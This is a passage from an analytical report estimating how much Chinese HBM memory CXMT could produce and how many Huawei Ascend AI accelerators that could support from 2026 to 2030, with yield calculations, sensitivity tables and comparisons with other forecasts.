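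The drawback is that the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before stacking, as it does in ordinary HBM production. Each die joins whatever lies in the same position on the other four wafers, and one bad die can ruin the stack. If defects fall at random, the share of five-layer stacks without a bad die is the die yield to the fifth power:

- at CXMT's estimated HBM3 die yield of 35%: 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.5%;
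- at the 80% reported for its DDR5: 0.80⁵ ≈ 33%;
- at 95%: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Bonding failures would reduce these figures further. Spare circuits could rescue some stacks, and defects often cluster near wafer edges, which would concentrate the bad dies in fewer stacks. But the yield of CXMT's current HBM dies is clearly too low for this method, so Huawei would need a die that is smaller or easier to make.

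A five-layer stack also holds less memory than an eight-layer one. If one layer contains the controllers and the other four are 24-gigabit DRAM dies, the stack would hold 12 GB, half as much as each stack in the 96 GB 950DT.

The method appeals to China because its main tools are easier to buy. Epoch AI lists the machines that bond whole wafers as outside the export controls, and YMTC already bonds wafers to make flash memory. Huawei also has some experience, from a 2026 phone processor with two bonded layers. A five-layer stack is harder because it needs TSVs through several wafers, and the US controls some of the equipment for making TSVs.

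### How close is it to a product?

ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real chips, according to 李, so Huawei must have made working samples, though perhaps not many. Even at a yield of 0.5%, which is far too low for mass production, a set of wafers with 600 positions would provide about three good stacks, enough for a conference paper.

News reports from November could not establish how close the design was to commercial production (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the design is related to HiBL or HiZQ (王, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, 2026). SK Hynix, which has far more experience, is waiting until HBM5 to adopt hybrid bonding (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Huawei has more reason to take the risk because it can't legally buy ordinary HBM, but it would be surprising if this memory supplied many accelerators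 before the end of the decade.

### CXMT's custom DRAM

CXMT may be trying to avoid the HBM standard as well. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, July 2026) describes a Korean report that the company was turning to custom 3D DRAM and to chips that stack memory and processor together. Chip designers had reportedly asked Samsung about similar products, but Samsung and SK Hynix were cautious because their profits come from selling standard memory in large volumes.

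Putting memory directly on top of the processor would let the number of connections between them grow as fast as computing power, because the connections could cover the processor's whole surface. An HBM stack connects through the edge of the processor die. If a designer doubles the die's length and width, its area and computing power quadruple, but its edge only doubles. The disadvantage of putting memory on top is that the processor heats it, and hot DRAM cells lose their charge faster and need refreshing more often.

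Chinese companies have made several sample chips and have projects with customers, according to Sohail. It is unclear whether the chips can match HBM in running AI models, what they will cost, and how many will work. This is a single secondhand report, so it is weak evidence of a change in CXMT's plans.

CXMT is at least developing the bonding technique. In an ISSCC paper, it describes a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip with bonded wafers and vertical transistors, which could make memory cells smaller. But DDR5 is commodity DRAM, so this chip is not a replacement for HBM.

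### Is slower memory good enough?

In September 2025, ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, Patel and colleagues considered whether China could use LPDDR or GDDR instead of HBM. They concluded that neither was suitable for large-scale inference or for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning.

Their point about reinforcement learning is strong. In this training, a model writes many attempts at a problem and the training program rewards the better ones, so most of the work is decode. At the speeds in the table above, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes 27 minutes on a 950PR and 8 minutes on a 96 GB 950DT. If the program waits for every attempt before it updates the model, each round takes more than three times as long on the 950PR. Developers can reduce the wait by updating the model while some attempts are still running, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly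 outdated version of itself.

The article's claim about inference is too broad, because slower memory is useful when prefill is separated from decode. The article itself lists this technique among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to the controls.

Prices also favour the 950PR. In September 2026, three of them cost about as much as one 950DT, according to prices reported by Reuters. Together, the three have 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with the 950DT's 4 TB/s, and three times its computing power. An operator could split the 80 GB model among them and read it in 0.017 seconds instead of 0.020, though communication between them would take up some or all of the time saved. This approach replaces scarce memory with processor dies, which Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in surplus. Epoch AI warns that pairing less HBM with each unit of computing power could eventually make SMIC's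 output the bottleneck, and this approach carries the same risk.

Software can reduce the need for bandwidth. Storing weights as 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers shrinks a model of 70 billion weights from 140 GB to 35 GB, as TrendForce notes, so a 950PR can read it in 0.022 seconds instead of 0.088. The 950DT speeds up by the same factor, so it remains 2.5 times as fast. Multi-token prediction can narrow the gap by using the 950PR's idle arithmetic units. The model predicts several tokens ahead, then checks them all with a single reading of the weights.

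Software can matter more than the difference between the two memories. Epoch AI cites a test on Nvidia hardware in which one program produced 9,228 tokens per second per accelerator and another only 1,920, at the same speed for each user. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and better methods would help Nvidia's customers too.

Huawei's performance claims for the 950PR are of little use for judging decode speed. Huawei advertises the Atlas 350, a card with the lower-grade 950PR, as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for China. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* points out that nobody can verify it because the H20 doesn't support that format natively. The H20 has about 2.9 times the card's memory bandwidth, at 4 TB/s compared with 1.4 TB/s.

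Huawei plans to keep selling two versions of each accelerator, at least for the next generation, but has not said what memory the 960PR will use. Epoch AI saw no sign in the roadmap of a wider move away from HBM, though it thought a severe shortage could change that. Faster LPDDR would make such a move easier. CXMT will present an interface for LPDDR6, the next generation of LPDDR, that runs at 17.6 gigabits per second per connection. With the 1,500 connections estimated for the 950PR, this interface would provide about 3.3 TB/s, slightly more than the 910C gets from eight stacks of HBM2E.

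## How many accelerators could the memory supply support in 2026?

Chinese HBM could support about 250,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026 if CXMT expands as fast as Wang and colleagues forecast. The real number is probably lower, because CXMT was still struggling to make HBM reliably in mid-2026. Huawei can still ship more than a million accelerators, since most of them use foreign HBM or none at all. Epoch AI estimates the total at 1.5 million, and shipment figures for the first half of the year suggest 1.2 million to 1.5 million.

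### From wafers to accelerators

This formula converts HBM wafers into finished accelerators:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × stack yield ÷ dies per stack ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

"Wafers" here means the wafers whose memory reaches finished accelerators during the year, which is far fewer than CXMT starts that year. Stack yield covers every loss between the raw wafer and the tested stack, and packaging yield covers losses when a packaging company joins stacks to processors. Multiplying the result by Huawei's share of the stacks gives the number of Huawei accelerators.

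| Input | Value for 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 106,000 | Forecast by Wang and colleagues, with Epoch AI's five-month lag |
| Dies per wafer | 500 | Assumption, from likely die sizes |
| Stack yield | 25% | Model by Wang and colleagues |
| Dies per stack | 8 | Epoch AI's reading of the 96 GB 950DT |
| Stacks per accelerator | 4 | Huawei's documentation for the 950DT |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption |
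| Huawei's share of CXMT's stacks | 75% | Epoch AI's assumption |

CXMT has not disclosed the size of its HBM die, so the number of dies per wafer is a guess. At the density implied by SK Hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit die would cover about 100 mm², and a 300 mm wafer would hold about 640 of them. But the 96 GB 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, so each die in an 8-high stack must hold 24 gigabits. At the same density, that die would cover 150 mm², and a wafer would hold only about 420. A figure of 500 dies per wafer implies a die of about 125 mm², which may be generous to CXMT because its current process is roughly equivalent to the one SK Hynix used for HBM3.

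### The calculation for CXMT

With Epoch AI's five-month lag from wafer to accelerator, accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If its HBM starts rose steadily from zero to 5,000 a month during 2025, and then to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, the total is:

- August to December 2025: about 20,000 wafers
- January to July 2026: about 86,000 wafers
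- together: about 106,000 wafers

The rest of the calculation follows the formula:

- dies: 106,000 × 500 = 53 million
- dies in working stacks: 53 million × 0.25 = 13.25 million
- stacks: 13.25 million ÷ 8 = 1.66 million
- Huawei's share: 1.66 million × 0.75 = 1.24 million
- working 950DTs: 1.24 million ÷ 4 × 0.8 = about 248,000

A common shortcut is to multiply the year-end rate of 30,000 wafers a month by 12. The table shows how much this changes the estimate when every other input stays the same.

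| Way of counting wafers | Wafers | Huawei 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| December rate for all 12 months | 360,000 | 844,000 |
| Wafers started during 2026 | 210,000 | 492,000 |
| Wafers that reach accelerators finished in 2026 | 106,000 | 248,000 |

Ignoring the production lag gives 3.4 times too many accelerators for 2026. CXMT starts about 59% of that year's HBM wafers after July, too late for them to become accelerators in 2026. The error is this large because CXMT is expanding so quickly; a producer with steady output could ignore the lag.

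Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC together could support 240,000 950DTs, whereas adding XMC's smaller output to the 248,000 calculated above gives 281,000. Timing explains most of the difference. Epoch AI says that its two timing adjustments reduce its 2026 estimate fourfold, slightly more than in this calculation. A fourfold reduction would leave about 90,000 wafers, so Epoch AI probably assumes that production grows more slowly at first and faster later. With 90,000 wafers and the other inputs unchanged, the two companies would support 239,000 950DTs, close to Epoch AI's estimate. This match doesn't confirm the guess of 500 dies, because a lower die count with a higher yield would give the same result.

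### What could change the result

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Huawei 950DTs |
|---|---|
| None | 248,000 |
| 40% stack yield | 397,000 |
| 20% stack yield | 199,000 |
| 420 dies per wafer | 209,000 |
| 87% packaging yield | 270,000 |
| 12-high stacks, with a 20.5% stack yield | 136,000 |
| CXMT's expansion starts six months late | 84,000 |

The 40% yield that Morgan Stanley reported in December comes too late to help much in 2026, because the wafers for that year's accelerators were already in production by July. The 12-high row applies to the 144 GB version of the 950DT that Huawei originally announced. That version needs 50% more dies per stack than the smaller one, and more of its stacks fail, so Huawei can build almost twice as many accelerators with the smaller version.

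A production delay would most reduce the number of accelerators that the memory supply could support in 2026, and there is good evidence of one. Wccftech reported that CXMT's HBM3 had been delayed until the second half of 2026, and volume production of HBM3E reportedly began only in November. HBM from wafers started in November would not reach finished accelerators until about April 2027.

Wang and colleagues knew about CXMT's problems when they made their forecast, so it may already allow for some of this delay. CXMT may also have started plenty of HBM wafers early in the year for trial production, though probably with yields below 25%. Even so, 248,000 better describes how many accelerators CXMT could have supported if its expansion had gone to plan. A figure nearer 100,000 fits the news reports from late 2026 better.

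### Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total by matching each accelerator to the memory it can use. The table's bandwidth column lists Huawei's advertised figures.

| Accelerator and memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, without HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 | 31% |
| 910C, foreign stacks | 430,000 | 344,000 | 36% |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 25% |
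| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8% |
| Total | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 | 100% |

Chinese HBM supports only 16% of these accelerators and 14% of their computing power. Foreign stacks, either old stock or smuggled, support 44% of the computing power. The 950PR makes up half of the units but less than a third of the memory bandwidth, so the computing power total overstates Huawei's ability to generate answers quickly. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

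The computing total also depends on whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed. If every 950PR were the lower grade and the 950DT ran at the speed implied by Huawei's cabinet specifications, the same 1.5 million accelerators would provide about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of these four numbers are better supported than others. The 750,000 is the number Huawei planned to ship, according to Tom's Hardware, and was not calculated from memory supply. CXMT makes enough LPDDR for that many 950PRs, so processor dies or demand would limit shipments before memory did. The 430,000 depends on how much of the stockpile remained, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own smuggling estimate speculative.

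Epoch AI points out that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a reported shipping plan, and the two figures may partly reflect the same expectations inside Huawei. Actual shipments are a better test of the estimate.

### Do shipments match?

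The market researcher IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first.

Huawei's shipments accelerated during 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's total for Huawei that year as about 812,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, so all three are probably counting the same thing. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) puts Huawei's first-half shipments at between 300,000 and 400,000, or 37% to 49% of the year's total. If 2026 follows the same pattern, the full-year total will be between 1.16 million and 1.55 million.

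Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is near the top of that range. A single year is a poor guide to the next, especially when Huawei is changing products and running out of one kind of memory.

The first-half figure also helps test estimates of the stockpile. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for late 2026, so nearly all of the 572,000 accelerators must have been 950PRs, 910Cs and older models. Patel and colleagues' shipment numbers imply that Huawei started the year with enough foreign stacks for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. In that case, it would have needed to ship more than 500,000 950PRs by June, about two thirds of the number it planned for the whole year, even though the first card with that chip launched only in March. A larger stockpile, closer to Epoch AI's estimate, fits the shipments better. Smuggled stacks, or accelerators that Huawei finished in 2025 and shipped later, could also account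 for some of the shipments.

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by the end of August. Customers may have ordered everything Huawei could make for the rest of the year. But if Huawei had nearly finished making the 910C, almost all of its growth in the second half would have to come from the two versions of the 950. If it had shipped all 430,000 910Cs by the end of June, along with 142,000 950PRs, it would then need to ship 608,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs by December to match Epoch AI's total.

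The 950DT is the most likely to fall short, because it arrived late in the year and depends on the scarcest memory. If CXMT's expansion ran six months late, Chinese HBM would support 84,000 of them. If smuggled stacks cost $1,000 each instead of Epoch AI's $360, the sum Epoch AI attributes to smuggling would buy enough for about 29,000 more. Under both assumptions, with the other two models unchanged, Huawei's total would be about 1.3 million accelerators, or 775,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would lose 14% of its accelerators and 12% of its computing power, including nearly two thirds of its 950DTs, its newest and fastest model.

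### Why other forecasts differ

Two earlier forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 give very different numbers of accelerators, partly because they convert stacks into accelerators differently. The last column uses the same conversion for every forecast, assuming that Huawei gets 75% of the stacks and puts them in 950DTs with an 80% packaging yield.

| Estimate | Chinese stacks in 2026 | Original conversion | Original result | Huawei 950DTs on common assumptions |
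|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million | 8 stacks, no packaging losses | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 300,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026, if "dies" means stacks | 7 million | 8 stacks, 70% packaging yield | about 600,000 accelerators | 1,050,000 |
| The same forecast, if "dies" means dies | 875,000 | 8 stacks, 70% packaging yield | about 77,000 accelerators | 131,000 |
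| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 1.55 million, calculated from its result | 4 stacks, 80% packaging yield | 240,000 950DTs | 233,000 |
| Worked example above | 1.66 million | 4 stacks, 80% packaging yield | 248,000 950DTs | 248,000 |

Epoch AI's own result is slightly higher than its figure in the last column because it gives Huawei all of XMC's output.

The forecast by Patel and colleagues almost matches Epoch AI's, partly by coincidence. Their 2 million stacks would make 250,000 910Cs only if no package failed and every stack went to Huawei. At an 80% packaging yield, they would make 200,000. Epoch AI assumes fewer stacks and allocates some to Huawei's rivals, but it counts 950DTs, which need only half as many stacks each as 910Cs. The forecasts also differ in computing power, since 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs would provide 200,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, while 240,000 950DTs would provide 120,000.

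Patel and colleagues also predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected 300,000 for the year, but Huawei shipped nearly twice that many in the first half alone. They wrote before Huawei announced the 950PR, and they expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of 2025. The 950PR and accelerators that use foreign stacks make up almost 80% of Epoch AI's total. Patel and colleagues' estimate of CXMT's output was not the main reason their forecast was too low, since later estimates of that output are lower.

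Grunewald and Akula forecast 600,000 accelerators, which is possible only if their 7 million "dies" are really stacks. They called the estimate highly uncertain.

CXMT could make far fewer than seven million stacks on the wafer forecast used here. At eight dies per stack, it would need 56 million good dies to make seven million, but the 106,000 wafers hold only 53 million dies in total, so even a perfect yield would not be enough. At a 25% yield, CXMT would need 448,000 wafers, more than it would process in a full year at its December rate.

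Taken literally, 7 million dies would make 875,000 stacks, about half as many as in the worked example and much closer to the other forecasts. Grunewald and Akula may have started with a reasonable number of dies and treated it as a number of stacks when calculating accelerators. Or they may have meant stacks and expected CXMT to use many more wafers for HBM. The published calculation is consistent with both explanations, so their figure of 600,000 is a poor basis for estimating China's output in 2026.

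### What is left for Huawei's rivals?

If Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's stacks, about 414,000 remain for everyone else. At an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 83,000 accelerators with four stacks each, or 41,000 with eight.

Huawei's assumed 75% share may be too high. Huawei shipped 812,000 of the 1.65 million accelerator cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, or 49%, according to IDC figures reported by The Decoder. If CXMT divided its HBM in the same proportion, Huawei would have enough for about 163,000 950DTs, and its rivals could build 168,000 accelerators with four stacks each. However, Huawei's share of cards understates its share of HBM demand if its rivals' accelerators use less memory.

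The table compares IDC's figures for the main Chinese designers. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives only percentages for Huawei's rivals, so their numbers here are estimates based on a total market of about 2 million accelerators, calculated from Nvidia's 678,000 shipments and 34% share. Kunlunxin is the chip unit of the internet company Baidu, and Hygon designs processors.

| Company | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in the first half of 2026 |
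|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | no figure | about 60,000 |

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 accelerators in six months. Their share of CXMT's HBM could support less than a quarter of that number in the whole year, even with only four stacks per accelerator, so most of the accelerators they shipped must have used other memory.

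Huawei's rivals may use hardly any Chinese HBM in 2026. T-Head and Cambricon did not expect to use CXMT's HBM3E in products before 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. If no rival is ready to buy in 2026, CXMT could sell Huawei everything it makes. Huawei would then have enough HBM for about 331,000 950DTs if CXMT expands on its original schedule, or 112,000 if the expansion runs six months late. But CXMT could instead keep some stacks for customers planning 2027 launches.

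Huawei's Chinese rivals also could not have made all of their accelerators from their share of the foreign stockpile if each one used four stacks. If Huawei received 80% of the total, its rivals had about 2.6 million stacks. In 2025 alone, they shipped about 838,000 accelerators, which would have required 4.2 million stacks at four stacks each and an 80% packaging yield. Many of these accelerators must therefore use fewer stacks or a different kind of memory, unless the rivals obtained much more foreign HBM than estimated here.

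This makes it hard to predict how badly an HBM shortage will hurt each company. A designer whose accelerators use LPDDR or GDDR can keep expanding, while one that relies on foreign HBM has to find more on the grey market or wait for CXMT to supply it. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks still increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. By October the shortage was more visible. Popa notes that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, and Reuters' sources said Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output.

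## How many accelerators a year could it support from 2027 to 2030?

Chinese HBM could support between about 560,000 and 2 million accelerators in 2028, and between 940,000 and 5.2 million much more powerful ones in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's share of the 2028 supply would give it just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of what Nvidia will produce that year. Memory will probably remain the main limit on Chinese accelerator output through 2028. By 2030 China could run short of processor dies instead, if CXMT keeps expanding and Huawei keeps putting more silicon into each accelerator.

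### Low, middle and high cases

The figures in the next two tables are this report's own calculations. They use the same formula and five-month production lag as the 2026 estimate, but count memory in gigabytes because future accelerators will use different stacks. They cover only Chinese HBM and treat every accelerator as a Huawei model, even if another company designs it.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Origin |
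|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM expansion to the end of 2028 | Six months late | On time | On time | Forecast by Wang and colleagues |
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month, end of 2030 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 304,000 | Capacity if growth stops in 2028, continues or follows Citrini's forecast; HBM shares of 20%, 26% and 32%, the last two from Epoch AI |
| XMC's HBM output | None | A tenth of CXMT's | A tenth of CXMT's | Epoch AI |
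| Stack yield in 2027, 2028 and 2030 | 25%, 25%, 25% | 35%, 40%, 50% | 50%, 60%, 60% | Estimates for 2026 and CXMT's reported target |
| Memory per wafer before losses | 1,500 GB | 1,500 GB | 1,500 GB | Assumption of 500 dies with 24 gigabits each |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | 80% | Epoch AI |

The low yield is the model estimate by Wang and colleagues, which matches Nomura's December figure. The middle yield for 2028 is Morgan Stanley's 40%. For 2027 it is 35%, because about a third of that year's memory comes from wafers that CXMT started in 2026, when yields were probably nearer 25%. CXMT's reported target for the second quarter of 2027 is 50% to 70%. In the middle case, CXMT reaches the bottom of that range three years late.

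The high case assumes no more wafers than the middle case before 2029, because Wang and colleagues already account for government pressure on CXMT to make more HBM, and the news since June has been about delays.

The results are based on the assumption that Chinese HBM goes into the 96 GB Ascend 950DT in 2027, the 288 GB Ascend 960 in 2028 and a 384 GB Ascend 980 in 2030. These count as 0.5, 1 and 4 H100-equivalents respectively. Huawei has published only the 980's planned launch in 2029, so Epoch AI guessed its specifications.

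| Year and case | HBM wafers that reach accelerators | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 low | 235,000 | 730,000 | 370,000 |
| 2027 middle | 424,000 | 1.85 million | 930,000 |
| 2027 high | 424,000 | 2.65 million | 1.3 million |
| 2028 low | 536,000 | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| 2028 middle | 798,000 | 1.33 million | 1.33 million |
| 2028 high | 798,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
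| 2030 low | 1.2 million | 940,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2030 middle | 1.83 million | 2.87 million | 11.5 million |
| 2030 high | 2.78 million | 5.2 million | 21 million |

The middle case for 2028 works out as follows:

- memory on the wafers: 798,000 × 1,500 GB = 1.2 billion GB
- memory in working stacks: 1.2 billion × 0.40 = 479 million GB
- memory in working accelerators: 479 million × 0.80 = 383 million GB
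- accelerators: 383 million ÷ 288 = 1.33 million

For 2027, the low case is the better estimate because its six-month delay is close to the delay that has already occurred. The middle case would also require Chinese HBM to supply several times as many accelerators as in 2026.

If CXMT's dies are larger than assumed and only 420 fit on a wafer, every result falls by 16%.

### Why more memory per accelerator doesn't always mean less computing power

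Chinese HBM supply more than doubles between 2027 and 2028 in the middle case, but the number of accelerators falls because a 960 holds three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT. The next table divides the same 383 million GB among different models. It is only illustrative, because Huawei won't be selling the 980 in 2028 and plans to launch the 970 only at the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 970 with the same 288 GB as the 960 but twice the computing power.

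| Accelerator | Memory each | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Combined bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 96 GB | 4.0 million | 2.0 million | 16 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 144 GB | 2.7 million | 1.3 million | 11 million TB/s |
| 960 | 288 GB | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 11 million TB/s |
| 970 | 288 GB | 1.3 million | 2.7 million | 19 million TB/s |
| 980 | 384 GB | 1.0 million | 4.0 million | Not announced |

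Going from 96 to 288 GB per accelerator cuts the number of accelerators to a third in every case. Total computing power falls by a third if the new chip is a 960 and rises by a third if it is a 970. Unit counts are therefore a poor measure of China's progress after 2026, because Huawei could ship fewer accelerators in a year but more computing power.

The small 950DT looks better than the 960 in this table on both computing power and bandwidth, but Huawei has other reasons to build the 960. A large model fits on fewer accelerators when each has more memory, so less data has to travel between them. A data centre also needs fewer cards and cables for the same total. But if memory stays as scarce as it was in late 2026, Huawei could sell a 960 with less memory, as it appears to have done with the 950DT.

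### Epoch AI's estimate for 2028

Epoch AI estimates only Huawei's output and expects other designers to take a growing share of CXMT's memory. It assumes Huawei gets 70% of CXMT's HBM in 2027 and 65% in 2028, plus everything XMC makes. With those shares, the middle case for 2028 gives Huawei enough memory for about 910,000 Ascend 960s, equivalent to about the same number of H100s. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of just under a million, partly because both calculations use the same wafer forecast, so an error in that forecast would affect both.

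The estimate excludes smuggled stacks and accelerators without HBM. Accelerators without HBM could add a lot. If the 960PR uses ordinary memory, as the 950PR probably does, and Huawei ships 750,000 of them in a year, they would add about 750,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as many as all of Huawei's 960s with Chinese HBM would provide, though with much less memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as many as Huawei does with Chinese HBM. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, with Huawei's accelerators that use Chinese HBM having a total equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 under the forecast.

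### What if China made 2 million DRAM wafers a month?

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, with 2 million DRAM wafers a month and 30% of them used for HBM, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s with 16 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic each. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times Huawei's if it stayed at its 2028 level for two years.

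Two million wafers a month is well above what Citrini projects for either Samsung (1.14 to 1.45 million) or SK Hynix (1.18 million) in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. To reach it, China would have to overtake both companies, starting from the 600,000 or so a month that Citrini expects it to have once the factories now being equipped are running. CXMT accounts for most of Chinese capacity, and its announced projects would take it only to somewhat more than 600,000 a month.

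The calculation also rests on optimistic assumptions about the chip, namely that Huawei doubles performance with each generation, ships only 980s in 2030, and finds Chinese memory fast enough for them. Epoch AI describes the result as one scenario and the memory per chip as especially uncertain.

At Citrini's 1.4 million wafers, with the same 30% for HBM and everything else unchanged, the result falls in proportion:

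- HBM wafers a month: 1.4 million × 0.30 = 420,000, instead of 600,000
- H100-equivalents: 8.4 to 12.6 million
- Ascend 980s: 2.1 to 3.2 million

This is still a high estimate, because 1.4 million wafers requires CXMT to add capacity nearly three times as fast after 2028 as before.

The high case in the earlier table supports about as many accelerators as Epoch's scenario, with far fewer wafers, because it assumes higher yields. It assumes 334,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and a 60% stack yield. If Huawei got the same share of Chinese HBM as in 2028, it would account for about 14 million of the 21 million H100-equivalents in that case. Epoch's 12 to 18 million would fit yields of about a third to a half, if China increased its HBM wafers steadily through 2029 and 2030 and Huawei received 65% of the output.

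### Could smuggling fill the gap?

To test how much smuggling could matter, Epoch AI imagines that in 2028 Huawei obtains ten times as much foreign HBM as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible.

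The quantities support that. Forty billion dollars at that price buys 2.7 billion GB, or about 74 million 12-high stacks of 36 GB. China stockpiled a total of 13 million smaller stacks before the controls. At the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker asked for one stack in November 2026, the same memory would cost almost $300 billion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and to take 44% of the world's supply. Ten times Huawei's domestic supply is therefore about 40% of the world's HBM. Diverting that much would be noticed and would reduce Nvidia's own output.

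The scenario is useful mainly because it removes the memory shortage from the comparison. In it, Huawei would have about as much HBM as Nvidia but produce only a ninth as much computing power.

A smuggled flow equal to a tenth of Huawei's domestic supply seems more plausible. In 2028 that would be about 900,000 of the 36 GB stacks, over three times as much memory as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought Huawei in 2026. It would support about 90,000 more Ascend 960s. At the broker's price, the memory for each working accelerator would cost $40,000.

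Smuggling will probably matter more in 2027, when Chinese HBM is scarcer. The Information reported that the 960DT, due early that year, runs largely on Korean memory. If so, its early sales will depend on the grey market, and estimates based on Chinese wafers won't include them.

### Other forecasts

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, forecast that Huawei would make 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027, or 4 million on aggressive assumptions. These would provide 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, which McGuire put at 1% to 2% of Nvidia's output. The forecast of 2 million is close to the middle case of 1.85 million accelerators for 2027, but it includes accelerators without HBM and isn't based on a calculation of memory supply. McGuire started from public estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 and assumed that it would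 roughly double each year.

McGuire's forecast started too low. Its main case had Huawei making 400,000 accelerators in 2025, and its aggressive case had 800,000. IDC later counted about 800,000. For 2026 the two cases were 1 million and 2 million, and Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between them. McGuire's conclusion about Nvidia is less sensitive to such errors. Under the forecast, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing output.

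McGuire also estimated that importing three million Nvidia H200s, which have about the same peak computing power as H100s, would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If only accelerators with Chinese HBM count, the calculation above suggests 2029 or later, because even its high case for 2028 is only 2 million H100-equivalents.

The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* forecasts that Chinese companies will catch up on HBM4-class memory in 2028 and on AI processors in 2027 or 2028. For processors, it cites Huawei's accelerator revenue, which by its count grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But Huawei earned much of that revenue with TSMC's processor dies and Korean memory, so the growth is poor evidence of what Chinese factories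 can do. The $4.73 billion figure also looks high, because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, covering a Financial Times report, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for all of 2025 at $7.5 billion.

The same article cites a forecast that the Chinese AI chip market will reach $67 billion by 2030. If Chinese companies took that entire market by selling the middle case's 2.87 million accelerators, the average price would be about $23,000. A 950DT already costs $37,000 and has an eighth of the computing power of one of those accelerators. Either prices will fall a long way, or the forecast is based on fewer accelerators or much weaker ones.

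In contrast to all of these claims, Zuhair's *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* predicts a surplus that Chinese companies could export. In 2026, Huawei could not fill even its domestic orders. A surplus by 2030 would require both a very fast memory expansion and weak demand.

Forecasts of Chinese memory capacity have changed quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, their firm, SemiAnalysis, expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. This revision is a reason to take the high cases seriously, but it concerned ordinary DRAM capacity. CXMT has done well there, while HBM has run late.

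### Memory and chip performance in the gap with Nvidia

In explaining why Huawei trails Nvidia, Epoch AI writes that Huawei's constraint starts to shift from memory to chip performance by 2028. In Epoch's model, HBM still determines how many accelerators Huawei can finish in 2028.

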